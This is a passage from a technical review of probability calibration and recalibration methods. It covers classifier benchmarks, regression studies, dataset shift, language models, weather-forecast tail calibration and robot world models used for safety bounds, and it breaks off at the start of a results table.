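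The benchmark results are consistent with the theorems, because the theorems cover the worst case over all models and data, while a benchmark averages over a particular collection. The good results for smooth formulas suggest that most models in *CalArena* have errors that follow a simple curve. The guarantee for binning also covers only calibration, so it holds even when binning discards most of a model's information. More bins would discard less, but Berta and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed.

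Methods with a guarantee do not always score poorly. In the experiments with classical models, Venn-Abers prediction ranked ninth on Brier score out of 20 entries, including the uncorrected model, and it did not come last in any group. But its guarantee covers a pair of probabilities, and the benchmark scores a single probability computed from that pair.

A smooth formula is therefore the better choice for good average forecasts. An engineer who has to defend an error margin to a verifier may have to accept coarser forecasts, because a high average score on other models does not limit the error on a new one.

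### Regression

In 2023 Dheur and Ben Taieb ran what was then the largest study of calibration in neural network regression. They used 57 datasets of 135 to 50,000 cases each and trained three kinds of network. Two predicted a mixture of three normal distributions, one trained with log loss and the other with the CRPS, and the third predicted 64 quantiles. They compared four post-hoc methods, including three versions of quantile recalibration, with four methods that penalize miscalibration during training.

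Dheur and Ben Taieb measured calibration by the average gap between a probability level and the share of PIT values at or below it. The post-hoc methods had significantly smaller gaps than the training penalties for all three networks, but a worse CRPS for the two mixture networks. This is partly a result of the design, because they chose the strength of each training penalty so that the CRPS on validation data rose by at most 10%, and set no such limit for the post-hoc methods. Combining both approaches did not significantly improve calibration and made the CRPS and log loss worse.

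The linear version of quantile recalibration significantly increased the log loss, while the smooth version increased it only a little. The linear version does worse because it multiplies the predicted density between each pair of neighboring calibration PIT values by a constant, which is larger the closer the two values happen to be. A calculation shows that these random factors raise the expected log loss by about 0.42 even when the original model is perfect, however many calibration cases there are. A verifier that uses densities should therefore avoid the linear version.

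Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, then applied the correction during training. At each step, their method fits a smooth map to the PIT values of the current batch of 512 cases and adjusts the network to lower the log loss of the corrected distribution. After training, it fits a final map on a separate calibration set.

They tested this on the same collection of datasets, leaving 13 out of the main analysis because ten values made up more than half of the outcomes in each. On most datasets, the new method had a lower log loss than ordinary training followed by quantile recalibration. Calibration was similar, and the CRPS did not differ significantly. The gain was largest for networks that predict a single normal distribution, which suggests that the map partly compensates for an overly simple model. The method is no longer purely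 post-hoc, since the network's parameters depend on the map, and each training step takes almost twice as long.

### Shifted data

In all these experiments, the calibration and test data come from the same source. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* cites Ovadia and colleagues (2019) for the finding that calibration commonly degrades when the data change. To address this in image classifiers, Tomani and colleagues (2021) proposed altering the calibration images at random before fitting the correction. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can work only to the extent that the alterations resemble the changes after deployment.

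For newer image models, a correction fitted on clean data can even make calibration worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six classifiers on ImageNet and on versions of it with 19 types of corruption at five severity levels. As the corruption grew, calibration got worse for the three older classifiers, which were mostly overconfident, and improved for the three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which were underconfident on clean images.

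On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. It also helped the newer models under mild corruption, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. More flexible methods, including isotonic regression, also did worse than no correction at these levels.

Suppose, for example, that a two-class model is 80% confident in every clean case but right 90% of the time. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.63 raises its confidence to 90% to match its accuracy. On badly corrupted images, the original model's confidence and accuracy both drop to 65%, so it is calibrated by luck. The rescaled model is 73% confident on those images, which makes it overconfident by 8 percentage points.

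Requiring a temperature of at least 1 would have left this model unchanged, and so still underconfident on clean images. Hekler and colleagues note that such underconfidence may be preferable in medicine and other safety-critical uses.

Artificial corruption may not resemble real changes, so Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 models on eight image tasks with natural shifts. These included new hospital scanners, different staining of tissue samples and photographs of wild animals from new places. For single models, the most effective change was adding texture photographs, unrelated to any task, to the calibration set. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. Temperature scaling with these additions performed at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data.

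None of a classifier's labels is correct for a picture of a texture, so the textures presumably make the fitted forecasts less confident. That would explain why they helped under shift but often worsened calibration on unshifted data. The textures contain no information about the new hospital or scanner.

The advice changes for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models under shift, but adding textures often made their calibration worse. Recalibrating each model before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while recalibrating the average usually did better on unshifted data. An engineer therefore has to choose a procedure based on which conditions matter more.

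### Language models

*CalArena* does not include language models. Berta and colleagues note that next-token prediction involves so many classes that only a few methods, including temperature scaling, are practical.

According to Mattei and Loureiro, who cite 2025 work by Nakkiran and colleagues, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both on the next token and on their answers to questions. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and reasoning step by step before answering both damage this calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) observes that training on preferences can also substantially alter a model's confidence, and proposes fitting the calibration parameters while adapting the model instead of afterwards. A developer should at least refit any correction after each round of such training.

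A single temperature may not be enough, though. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measures how closely the outputs of 12 language models follow a target distribution. Even when the researchers used the best temperature in hindsight for each prompt, which no real user could do, ten of the models fit the target worse than they did after fine-tuning.

Raising the temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose a model simulates a die roll and gives "4" a probability of 50% and each other face 9.8%. The remaining 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 invalid tokens. At a temperature of 2, "4" is still more than twice as likely as any other face, and the model produces a valid roll only 19% of the time. In the experiments, most models' share of valid outputs also collapsed at temperatures above 1.5.

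### Rare events and sequences in benchmark scores

These benchmarks contain too few cases to test predictions of rare harm. The largest test sets in the regression studies hold 5,000 cases, so an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of appearing at least once in one of them. The 2024 study also measures calibration at 100 equally spaced levels, so errors beyond the 99% quantile hardly affect the result. Extreme outcomes are far more numerous in archives of weather forecasts.

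None of these experiments included shifts caused by a system's own actions, such as those that occur when an agent adopts a new policy. The benchmarks also score each forecast separately, while a verifier combines many forecasts into one bound. Suppose the true risk of harm is 1% at every step, and one correction gives 0.5% while another gives 1.5%. Both have the same expected Brier score. Over 100 steps, the true risk is 63%, but the first correction implies 39% and the second 78%, so only the second gives a valid upper bound.

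## Archives of real forecasts and their extreme outcomes

Weather services keep long records of their forecasts and of the weather that followed, including storms and downpours. Researchers can use these archives to test whether a correction that works on average also works for extremes. Most of the evidence concerns EMOS, one of the most common corrections in research and daily forecasting.

### What EMOS gains in ordinary weather

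Baran and colleagues compared a year of one-day-ahead wind forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with readings from 228 German stations, 83,220 cases in all. The raw ensemble was much too narrow: its range should have contained 96% of the outcomes but contained only 45%. After recalibration by ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) with a truncated normal distribution, the 96% prediction interval contained 92% of them. The average interval width grew from 1.8 to 6.4 m/s, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, fell by 17%.

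Strong winds benefited much less. Baran and colleagues measured this with a threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen wind speed:

| Thresholds included | Raw ensemble | EMOS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary CRPS) | 1.263 | 1.045 | 17% |
| Above 10 m/s | 0.211 | 0.200 | 5% |
| Above 12 m/s | 0.113 | 0.110 | 3% |
| Above 15 m/s | 0.043 | 0.042 | 2% |

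Only about 2% of the observed winds exceeded 15 m/s, and the 95% margin on each score in the last row is about 0.02. A year of data from 228 stations is therefore too little to measure the gain for such winds precisely.

Recalibration also improved forecasts overall in other archives. In *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024), a variant of EMOS reduced the CRPS of European Centre forecasts for Germany from 1.03 to 0.73 and raised the coverage of their prediction intervals from 63% to 95%. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) reports that simple EMOS gave the largest single improvement over the raw ensemble. Each more elaborate version, with additional weather variables, improved the CRPS by about another 5%.

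Distributions with heavier tails forecast strong winds better in some datasets but not in others. In the German data, versions of EMOS based on extreme value distributions scored slightly better than the truncated normal above all three thresholds. Baran and colleagues then tested the same methods on a much larger archive, with 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia and about 1.6 million forecasts for each lead time from 1 to 15 days. In that archive, the truncated normal was best for strong winds at lead times beyond three days. The untruncated extreme value version had the best overall score, but it gave negative wind speeds an average probability of about 2.5%.

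### Tail calibration

A score combines calibration with information, so a small gain above 15 m/s doesn't show whether the stated probabilities of strong wind are right. Allen, Koh and colleagues define tail calibration to check this. Its two parts concern how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and by how much.

The first part is occurrence. The ratio

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)]

compares the true frequency of exceeding the threshold with the average forecast probability of doing so. It must approach 1 as t rises toward the highest possible outcome. A ratio of 2 means that exceedances happen twice as often as predicted.

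The second part is severity. For each outcome above the threshold, the excess PIT is

(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

and these values must become uniform as t rises. Suppose a forecast gives a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 0.5% chance of more than 15 mm. If 15 mm falls, the excess PIT for the 10 mm threshold is (0.995 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 0.75. Too many values near 1 mean that extreme outcomes are more severe than the forecasts imply.

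Both parts, occurrence and severity, are necessary. A forecaster who halves every probability above some high threshold gets the severity right, because halving does not change the proportions within the tail, but exceedances are twice as common as predicted. The "misinformed" forecaster gets the frequency right but the severity wrong. Occurrence alone is enough only for a forecaster who always issues the same distribution, because then getting the frequency right at every high threshold also determines the shape of the tail.

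Allen, Koh and colleagues use the excess PIT because directly comparing the forecast and true distributions of the excess can hide large errors. If both tails are heavy, the probability that the excess is at most 1 mm goes to zero under both distributions as the threshold rises. The difference between the two probabilities therefore also goes to zero, even if one tail is much heavier than the other.

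Neither probabilistic calibration nor tail calibration implies the other. Auto-calibration does imply tail calibration, so an uninformative forecast can pass a tail calibration check. For example, the climatological forecaster is tail calibrated overall, even though its tail is too heavy on calm days and too light on stormy ones. Allen, Koh and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the check within groups of similar situations, which matters for a safety bound because it has to hold in the situation at hand.

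### Heavy rain in central Europe

Allen, Koh and colleagues applied these checks to one-day-ahead rain forecasts from the European Centre, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 112 stations in 2017 and 2018. They compared the raw 51-member ensemble with a smoothed version that replaces the members with a logistic distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, and with two versions of EMOS, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution. They fitted both EMOS versions by minimizing the CRPS on 20 years of past weather.

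| Forecast | Overall calibration | Calibration for heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Too narrow, and biased toward too much rain | Very poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed ensemble | Apparently worse than the raw ensemble | Better than the raw ensemble |
| EMOS, logistic | Much better than the raw ensemble | Still very poor, with tails that are too light |
| EMOS, extreme value | Good | Good |

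The raw ensemble is bound to fail for extremes because it gives no probability to more rain than its wettest member predicts. The logistic version of EMOS is more worrying because it passes the usual checks but underestimates heavy rain. Its CRPS is about 1% better than that of the extreme value version, so a forecaster who chooses by CRPS would pick the logistic version despite its wrong tail.

The extreme value version did not pass every test. Allen, Koh and colleagues tested occurrence and severity at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, which are roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier rainfall. At 10 and 15 mm, both tests rejected all the other forecasts with p-values of practically zero. The p-values for the extreme value version were:

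| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The tests treat all pairs as independent, but one storm can bring rain to dozens of stations, so these p-values are probably too low. The high p-value at 15 mm, however, may partly reflect a lack of data. If 0.5% of the pairs exceed that threshold, that is only about 400 pairs.

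Such extremes are also mild by the standards of a safety case. Rain above 15 mm falls about once in 200 days at a typical station. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be expected less than once in the whole archive.

### Fitting EMOS with more weight on extremes

Forecasters can try to repair the tail without choosing a new distribution, by changing how they fit the coefficients. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, did this for three-day-ahead wind forecasts at 124 British stations. They used EMOS with a truncated normal distribution, and counted winds above 12.5 m/s as extreme, about 2.5% of the training data. Instead of minimizing the CRPS alone, they minimized

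average CRPS + γ × extra term

where γ sets the weight of the extra term. In one version this term is a tail penalty, which measures errors in both the occurrence and the severity of extremes. In another, it is the threshold-weighted CRPS. With γ = 5, the results on later data were as follows, relative to fitting by CRPS alone:

| Measure | With the tail penalty | With the threshold-weighted CRPS |
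|---|---|---|
| Tail miscalibration | 65% better | 45% better |
| Overall miscalibration | 187% worse | 14% worse |
| CRPS | 4.8% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.2% worse | 0.1% better |

The tail penalty reduced calibration error in the tail by 65% and raised overall calibration error by 187%. Comparing these percentages directly makes the penalty look worse than it is, because they have different baselines. The ordinary fit was well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated in the tail, so the overall increase was smaller in absolute terms than the tail reduction. This requires the original tail error to have been at least 2.9 times the overall error. If it was five times as large, for example 0.05 against 0.01, the penalty would reduce the tail error to about 0.017 and raise the overall error to about 0.029.

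A better reason for doubt is that the tail penalty worsened the forecasts' scores even on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which measures accuracy for strong winds. The forecasts became better calibrated for extremes but less informative. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead of the penalty achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in tail calibration with almost no loss of accuracy.

More flexible models did not solve the problem. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues trained a neural-network version of EMOS 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably well calibrated for extreme winds and others severely miscalibrated. An engineer who trains one network and checks only its average performance therefore can't tell how well calibrated it is for extremes. Adding either the threshold-weighted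 CRPS or the tail penalty made the networks more alike, but the first reduced the average tail miscalibration by 49% and the second by only 2%. A third type of model, which generates samples and assumes no particular distribution, was miscalibrated for extremes in all 100 runs.

An earlier study, *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025), shows why the extra term should be added to the ordinary score instead of replacing it. The study fitted EMOS to two-day-ahead forecasts for the same number of British stations. Fitting with only the threshold-weighted CRPS above the local 90th percentile improved that score by about 1.3% on new data but worsened the ordinary CRPS by 3.64%. Combining the two scores with γ = 20 kept nearly all the improvement and worsened the ordinary CRPS by only 1.58%.

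The amount of data also mattered. Fitting to 21 months of data from a single station improved the threshold-weighted score little or not at all. Consistent gains required pooling data from many stations, and higher thresholds required more stations. The robot engineer could likewise pool data from many warehouses, but this would help only if the warehouses have similar hazards.

**Weighting the outcomes.** Giving days with extreme outcomes more weight in the fit, or including them several times, is simpler but makes forecasts overpredict extremes. If g is the true density and each outcome y has weight w(y), the best forecast under a weighted proper score is a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of g. For example, if storms have a 1% chance and storm days get ten times the weight of other days, the best forecast gives storms a probability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99) = 9.2%.

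Wessel, Ferro and colleagues observed this effect when fitting with weights that grow with the observed wind speed. On extreme days, the CRPS was 26% better than with ordinary fitting. But the Brier score for whether winds would be extreme was 18% worse over all days, because the forecasts predicted too many extremes. Judging forecasts only on extreme days favors forecasts that exaggerate the chance of extremes. A safety bound computed from such a forecast at least errs toward caution, but the size of the error depends on the chosen weights, not on evidence about the risk.

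### Recalibrating a chosen range

The methods so far change how forecasters fit a correction with a fixed distribution. The outcome-conditional method of Wessel and Allen instead corrects each interval of the outcome range separately, whatever distribution the model produces. For electricity prices, one interval could contain all negative prices, and several others could cover the rest. The fit has two parts:

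1. For each interval from a to b, take the calibration cases whose outcomes fell inside it. Compute the rescaled value (F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)) for each, and fit a nondecreasing map T to these values, just as quantile recalibration does for ordinary PIT values.
2. Give each interval a positive constant that scales its probability up or down relative to the others, and adjust the constants until the average corrected probability of each interval equals its observed frequency.

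The second part takes several rounds because changing one constant affects the probabilities of all the intervals. In each round, the algorithm multiplies every constant by the observed frequency of its interval divided by that interval's current average probability.

To correct a new forecast, let m be the rescaled probability of the interval containing x, and M the total rescaled probability of all lower intervals. The corrected distribution function is

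M + m × T((F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)))

Suppose a forecast gives a 2% chance of a negative price and a 1% chance of a price below −€20, so −€20 is the median of the forecast's negative part. In the calibration set, only 30% of negative prices were below the equivalent median in their own forecasts, so T(0.5) = 0.3. If rescaling raises the chance of a negative price to 3%, the corrected chance of a price below −€20 is 0.3 × 3% = 0.9%, which is slightly lower than the original 1% even though negative prices have become more likely.

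The result is always a valid distribution because the corrected function rises continuously by m within each interval, each piece starts where the previous one ends, and the interval probabilities add up to 1.

Wessel and Allen also prove that it has outcome-conditional calibration on every chosen interval. The corrected probability of landing between a and x, divided by the corrected probability of the whole interval, is

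m × T((F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a))) / m

The factor m cancels, so the new rescaled value of an outcome is T applied to the old one. This new value is uniform for the same reason that PIT values are uniform after quantile recalibration. The average probability of each interval is correct because of how the constants were chosen.

The proofs assume that the true maps and constants are known. When they are estimated, the calibration holds approximately on the calibration set and carries over to new data only if conditions are similar. The method also does not guarantee overall probabilistic calibration, so Wessel and Allen test a version that applies ordinary quantile recalibration afterwards, although this second step can undo part of the first.

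### Results on standard datasets

Wessel and Allen tested the method on ten datasets of 768 to 45,730 cases, with two kinds of model and five intervals that each contain a fifth of the outcomes. They measured calibration error by summing the squared gaps between each of ten probability levels and the share of PIT values at or below it. For the intervals, they did the same with the rescaled values.

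On a dataset about superconducting materials, Bayesian linear regression gave these errors:

| Correction | Overall error | Average error within the five intervals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0056 | 0.497 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.0004 | 0.502 |
| Outcome-conditional | 0.0047 | 0.0013 |
| Outcome-conditional, then quantile | 0.0003 | 0.0035 |

Quantile recalibration removed almost all the overall error but none of the error within the intervals. An engineer who looked only at a PIT histogram would have concluded that the recalibration had worked. The outcome-conditional method had the lowest error within the intervals for both models on all ten datasets. In these tests, Wessel and Allen fitted the corrections on the training data. When they used held-out data instead, the outcome-conditional method still had the lowest error within the intervals in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and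 dataset.

These results apply to the intervals used in the fit. Wessel and Allen also measured the errors on intervals that become narrower toward the top, with boundaries at the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. Averaged over all ten datasets, the errors were:

| Correction | Five equal intervals | Intervals that narrow toward the top |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.252 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.178 | 0.226 |
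| Kuleshov and Deshpande's method | 0.021 | 0.119 |
| Outcome-conditional, five intervals | 0.009 | 0.155 |
| Outcome-conditional, 20 intervals | 0.013 | 0.133 |
| Outcome-conditional, repeated | 0.014 | 0.123 |

With five intervals, a single map covers the entire top fifth of the outcomes, and the many moderately high values determine most of its shape, so it can leave large errors in the top 1%. Kuleshov and Deshpande's 2022 method, which aims at auto-calibration, did better on the narrower intervals. In each of ten rounds, the repeated version finds the range with the largest error among 136 overlapping ranges and corrects it. It did almost as well as Kuleshov and Deshpande's method.

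An engineer who cares about a particular harmful range should therefore make it a separate interval, although fewer calibration cases will then fall inside that interval.

### Negative electricity prices

Wessel and Allen's main application has such a range. Electricity prices in Germany can fall below zero when supply exceeds demand, which happened in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. The original model is a neural network that forecasts the next day's hourly prices, using a flexible distribution that allows skewness and heavy tails. Every week, Wessel and Allen refitted each correction on the previous 182 days of forecasts and outcomes, then applied it to the following week. The results for 2019 and 2020 were:

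| Correction | CRPS (€/MWh) | Overall calibration error | Calibration error for negative prices | Predicted negative hours per actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 0.94 |
| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 0.97 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande's method | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 1.14 |
| Outcome-conditional | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 1.05 |

Overall calibration was already excellent, so quantile recalibration had almost nothing to correct, and it slightly increased the error for negative prices. The outcome-conditional method reduced that error by 92% but raised the CRPS by about 2%. Kuleshov and Deshpande's method, which had done best in the tail on the standard datasets, more than doubled the error for negative prices.

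The improvement was almost entirely in severity. The uncorrected model predicted 6% too few negative hours and the outcome-conditional version 5% too many, so neither was clearly better at predicting how often prices were negative. One likely reason is that the share of hours with negative prices rose from about 1.4% in 2015 to 3.4% in 2020, and a correction fitted on the past half-year can lag behind or overshoot such changes.

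When prices went negative, they usually fell less far below zero than the original model predicted. Correcting this made the forecasts more accurate about negative prices but also less cautious. If very negative prices were the harm, the correction would usually lower the computed risk, and a verifier would be assuming that the last six months were representative. An engineer who needs an upper bound could accept only corrections that raise the probability of severe outcomes, much like requiring a temperature of at least 1. The resulting forecasts would be less well calibrated, but the correction could not remove a safety margin the model already had.

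The fitting data also included examples of the rare outcome. A window of 182 days contains 4,368 hours, so at a rate of 1.9% it includes about 83 negative prices. Neighboring hours share the same weather and demand, so these count as fewer independent examples, but they were enough to estimate the general shape of the error. If a window contained no negative prices, the fitting rule would multiply the constant for that interval by zero, and the next week's forecasts would give negative prices zero probability.

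## Experiments in which a recalibrated model drives decisions

A better forecast score does not always lead to a better decision. A planner compares actions, so a forecast error matters only if it changes that comparison. Most experiments that use a recalibrated model to choose actions involve robots. Some measure reward, and others measure the coverage of prediction sets or the number of failures.

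### Planning for reward

Malik and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2019. One of them simulates a shop that must order enough perishable goods to avoid running out, but not so many that they spoil. A neural network forecasts the distribution of demand for each of the next five days. A planner tries 5,000 random sequences of orders, simulates each one 300 times with the model, and places the first order of the best sequence. The demand comes from three months of real sales of the 100 best-selling items at an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, which the network was not trained on.

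| Planner | Units wasted | Unmet demand (units) | Total loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,148 (1.0%) | 17,358 (5.4%) | 20,506 |
| Model with quantile recalibration | 7,466 (2.2%) | 9,327 (2.8%) | 16,793 |
| Fixed rule: stock 1.5 times the expected demand | 13,699 (4.1%) | 11,817 (3.5%) | 25,516 |

The percentages are shares of the units shipped. Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18%. Malik and colleagues report 14%, which does not match their totals. The planner with the original model had ordered too little, so recalibration nearly halved unmet demand but more than doubled waste. The reward counted a spoiled unit and a missing unit equally. With the same orders, the recalibrated planner would do worse than the original if a spoiled unit cost more than about 1.9 times as much as a missing one, but a planner optimizing for those costs would have ordered differently.

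Malik and colleagues also tested three simulated control tasks. The agent's model was an ensemble of neural networks with a separate logistic correction for each state variable. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged animal learns to run, the corrected agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On the other two tasks it did at least as well as the uncorrected agent.

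In a third experiment, an agent used a linear model to repeatedly choose the option with the highest plausible reward. Recalibration made no difference on two synthetic datasets that fitted the linear model. It increased the average reward on all four real datasets, though the margins of error overlap on one of them. On census data, for example, the average reward rose from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. These results suggest that recalibration helps most when the model's assumptions are wrong.

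None of these experiments measured safety. Malik and colleagues mention it only as an extension, noting that an agent is more likely to fail if it relies on a miscalibrated 90% interval to stay in a safe area. They also concede that a miscalibrated model can plan well as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but correct ranking is not enough for a verifier, which needs the probabilities themselves.

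### Uncertainty with the right ranking but the wrong size

A model of a four-legged robot shows that uncertainty estimates can rank errors correctly but get their size wrong. The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, is a learned simulator for training the robot's policy. A later version uses five predictors and lowers the reward where they disagree, to keep the policy away from situations the simulator predicts poorly. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the released model on ten 20-second recordings of the robot.

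The disagreement was strongly correlated with the errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it was far too small as an estimate of their standard deviation. If the estimate were correct and the errors were normal, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. Only 16% did at one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

Singh traces the shortfall partly to the design of the ensemble. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The software also feeds the average of the five predictions back to all of them at every simulated step, so their disagreement does not grow along with the error. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions instead, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

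Each predictor also outputs a standard deviation σ of its own, which training pushes toward zero. The training loss draws a random value from the predicted normal distribution and squares its distance from the outcome y. For a predicted mean μ, the expected loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

The loss is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the outcomes are, so it is not a proper scoring rule for the distribution. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The robot's policy never uses σ, but a verifier that used the predicted distributions without correcting them would treat the robot's movements as almost certain.

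Singh then tried to correct the disagreement by rescaling it. A single factor cannot work, because the factor needed to restore 68% coverage grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. Coverage within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the target at every horizon, but the tails remained too heavy. Over 100 steps, coverage within two standard deviations was 84% instead of 95%, so errors outside that range were about three times as common as a normal distribution implies.

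Even this success may be partly an artifact, because the released model may have been trained on the same ten recordings. Singh also trained new models and tested their factors on recordings they had not seen. Pooled over all recordings, coverage over 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 separate checks met the target. The separate factors for each horizon may also be inconsistent with any single transition model. Singh trained no policy, so the experiment does not show how much harm the wrong scale does in practice.

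### Predicting safety from camera images

A corrected forecast can also serve as a warning to an operator. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, forecast the safety of a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car on a two-lane track. A neural network controls each system directly from camera images. The predictor uses recent images to estimate the probability that the system will be safe a given number of steps later, for example that the racing car will be on the track. The car could leave the track and return before then, so this is not the probability of staying safe throughout.

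Mao and colleagues compared a single network that predicts safety directly with a two-part design, in which a world model forecasts the future and a second network classifies that future as safe or unsafe. For each predictor, they tried seven recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and an ensemble of slightly less strict variants of it worked best for the other two systems.

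These are the results for one of the direct predictors, a convolutional network:

| System | Steps ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Unsafe cases predicted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 27% |
| Racing car | 120 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 39% |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 54% |
| Physical car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 26% |
| Physical car | 60 | 0.181 | 0.061 | 37% |
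| Physical car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 43% |

Part of the original error probably comes from the training data, which Mao and colleagues resampled to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. If only 10% of real cases are unsafe, this resampling multiplies the predicted odds of danger by nine. A correction fitted on data with the real proportions can undo this.

The last column comes from the network's yes-or-no predictions, which get much worse at longer horizons. Recalibration doesn't prevent this because it adds no information, even though the corrected probabilities for the racing car stay well calibrated. Designs with a world model did better on the racing car, but the best of them still missed 34% of the unsafe cases 180 steps ahead.

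The results for the cart are harder to interpret. At 30 steps, the convolutional network's reported ECE before correction is 0.739 and its Brier score is 0.19. A Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE on the same forecasts, which is 0.55 here, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Mao and colleagues also attach an error margin to each corrected probability. They sort the forecasts into bins of equal size and draw many random samples, with replacement, from each bin. For each sample, they compute the difference between the average forecast and the share of safe outcomes. They set the margin so that about 95% of these differences fall within it, and conformal prediction guarantees that the difference for another sample from the same bin will also do so with at least 95% probability. On test data from the three systems, the differences fell within the margins 96% to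 99% of the time on average, and the average margins were 4 to 9 percentage points.

This guarantee covers the average over many cases in a bin, not any single case. It also assumes that the bin's data reflect the true probabilities. If every case in the safest bin was safe, every sample drawn from that data will be 100% safe, even if the real probability of harm is 1 in 1,000.

In the designs that forecast future images, the forecasts are often blurred or distorted, and the second network was not trained on such images. For the racing car, this network mistook 0.4% of unsafe cases for safe ones on ordinary images but 53% on 500 strongly distorted forecasts. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the network for each image so that it answered confidently and consistently across several altered copies of that image. Their tests of this step measured classification errors, but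 the adjustment could easily harm calibration because it rewards confidence.

### Reweighting for a changed policy

The predictors of Mao and colleagues watch a controller that never changes. A planner that acts on its forecasts creates a new policy, and the calibration set then has the wrong mix of states and actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, correct the mix by giving each calibration case a weight:

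w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

Here d(s) is how often a policy visits state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The probability of seeing a state, an action and a next state is the product of d, π and the transition probability. If the transition probability is the same under both policies, it cancels in the ratio, so the weight depends only on the state and action.

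Only 5% of the delivery robot's calibration steps were on the dangerous route A. If the new policy always takes route A, each step on A gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each step on the harmless route B gets zero. Weighting raises the frequency of harm from 0.001 to 0.02, which is the true risk per step on route A.

Reweighting works only if the old data overlap with the new policy. If the robot never tried a third route, d_old is zero there, and no weight can make up for the missing outcomes. Large weights are a milder form of the same problem. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. For the delivery robot's 10,000 calibration steps, it is 500, the number of steps on route A.

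Engineers rarely know the weights exactly, so Mittal and Gupta estimate them by training a classifier to tell old state-action pairs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, a pair gets the weight h / (1 − h), where h is the classifier's probability that the pair came from the new policy. The classifier doesn't need outcomes, but it needs state-action pairs from the new policy, and collecting them may mean running that policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

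Conformal prediction then counts each calibration error in proportion to its weight instead of equally, and treats the new case as an infinitely large error with its own weight. The 90% set is therefore unbounded if the new case has more than 10% of the total weight. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage is at least 90% minus the total variation distance between the true new mix of cases and the mix that the estimated weights imply.

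They tested the method on a released world model that predicts features of a robot arm's next camera image. The data were 192 transitions from 15 recordings of a real Franka arm picking, pushing and folding objects. They simulated a change of policy by making small movements common in the calibration data and large ones common in the test data. The model's errors grow with the size of the movement (the correlation is 0.80), so this makes the test cases harder. The sets had a nominal coverage of 90%:

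| Distance between old and new mix | Coverage without weights | Coverage with estimated weights | Coverage with weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size (estimated weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
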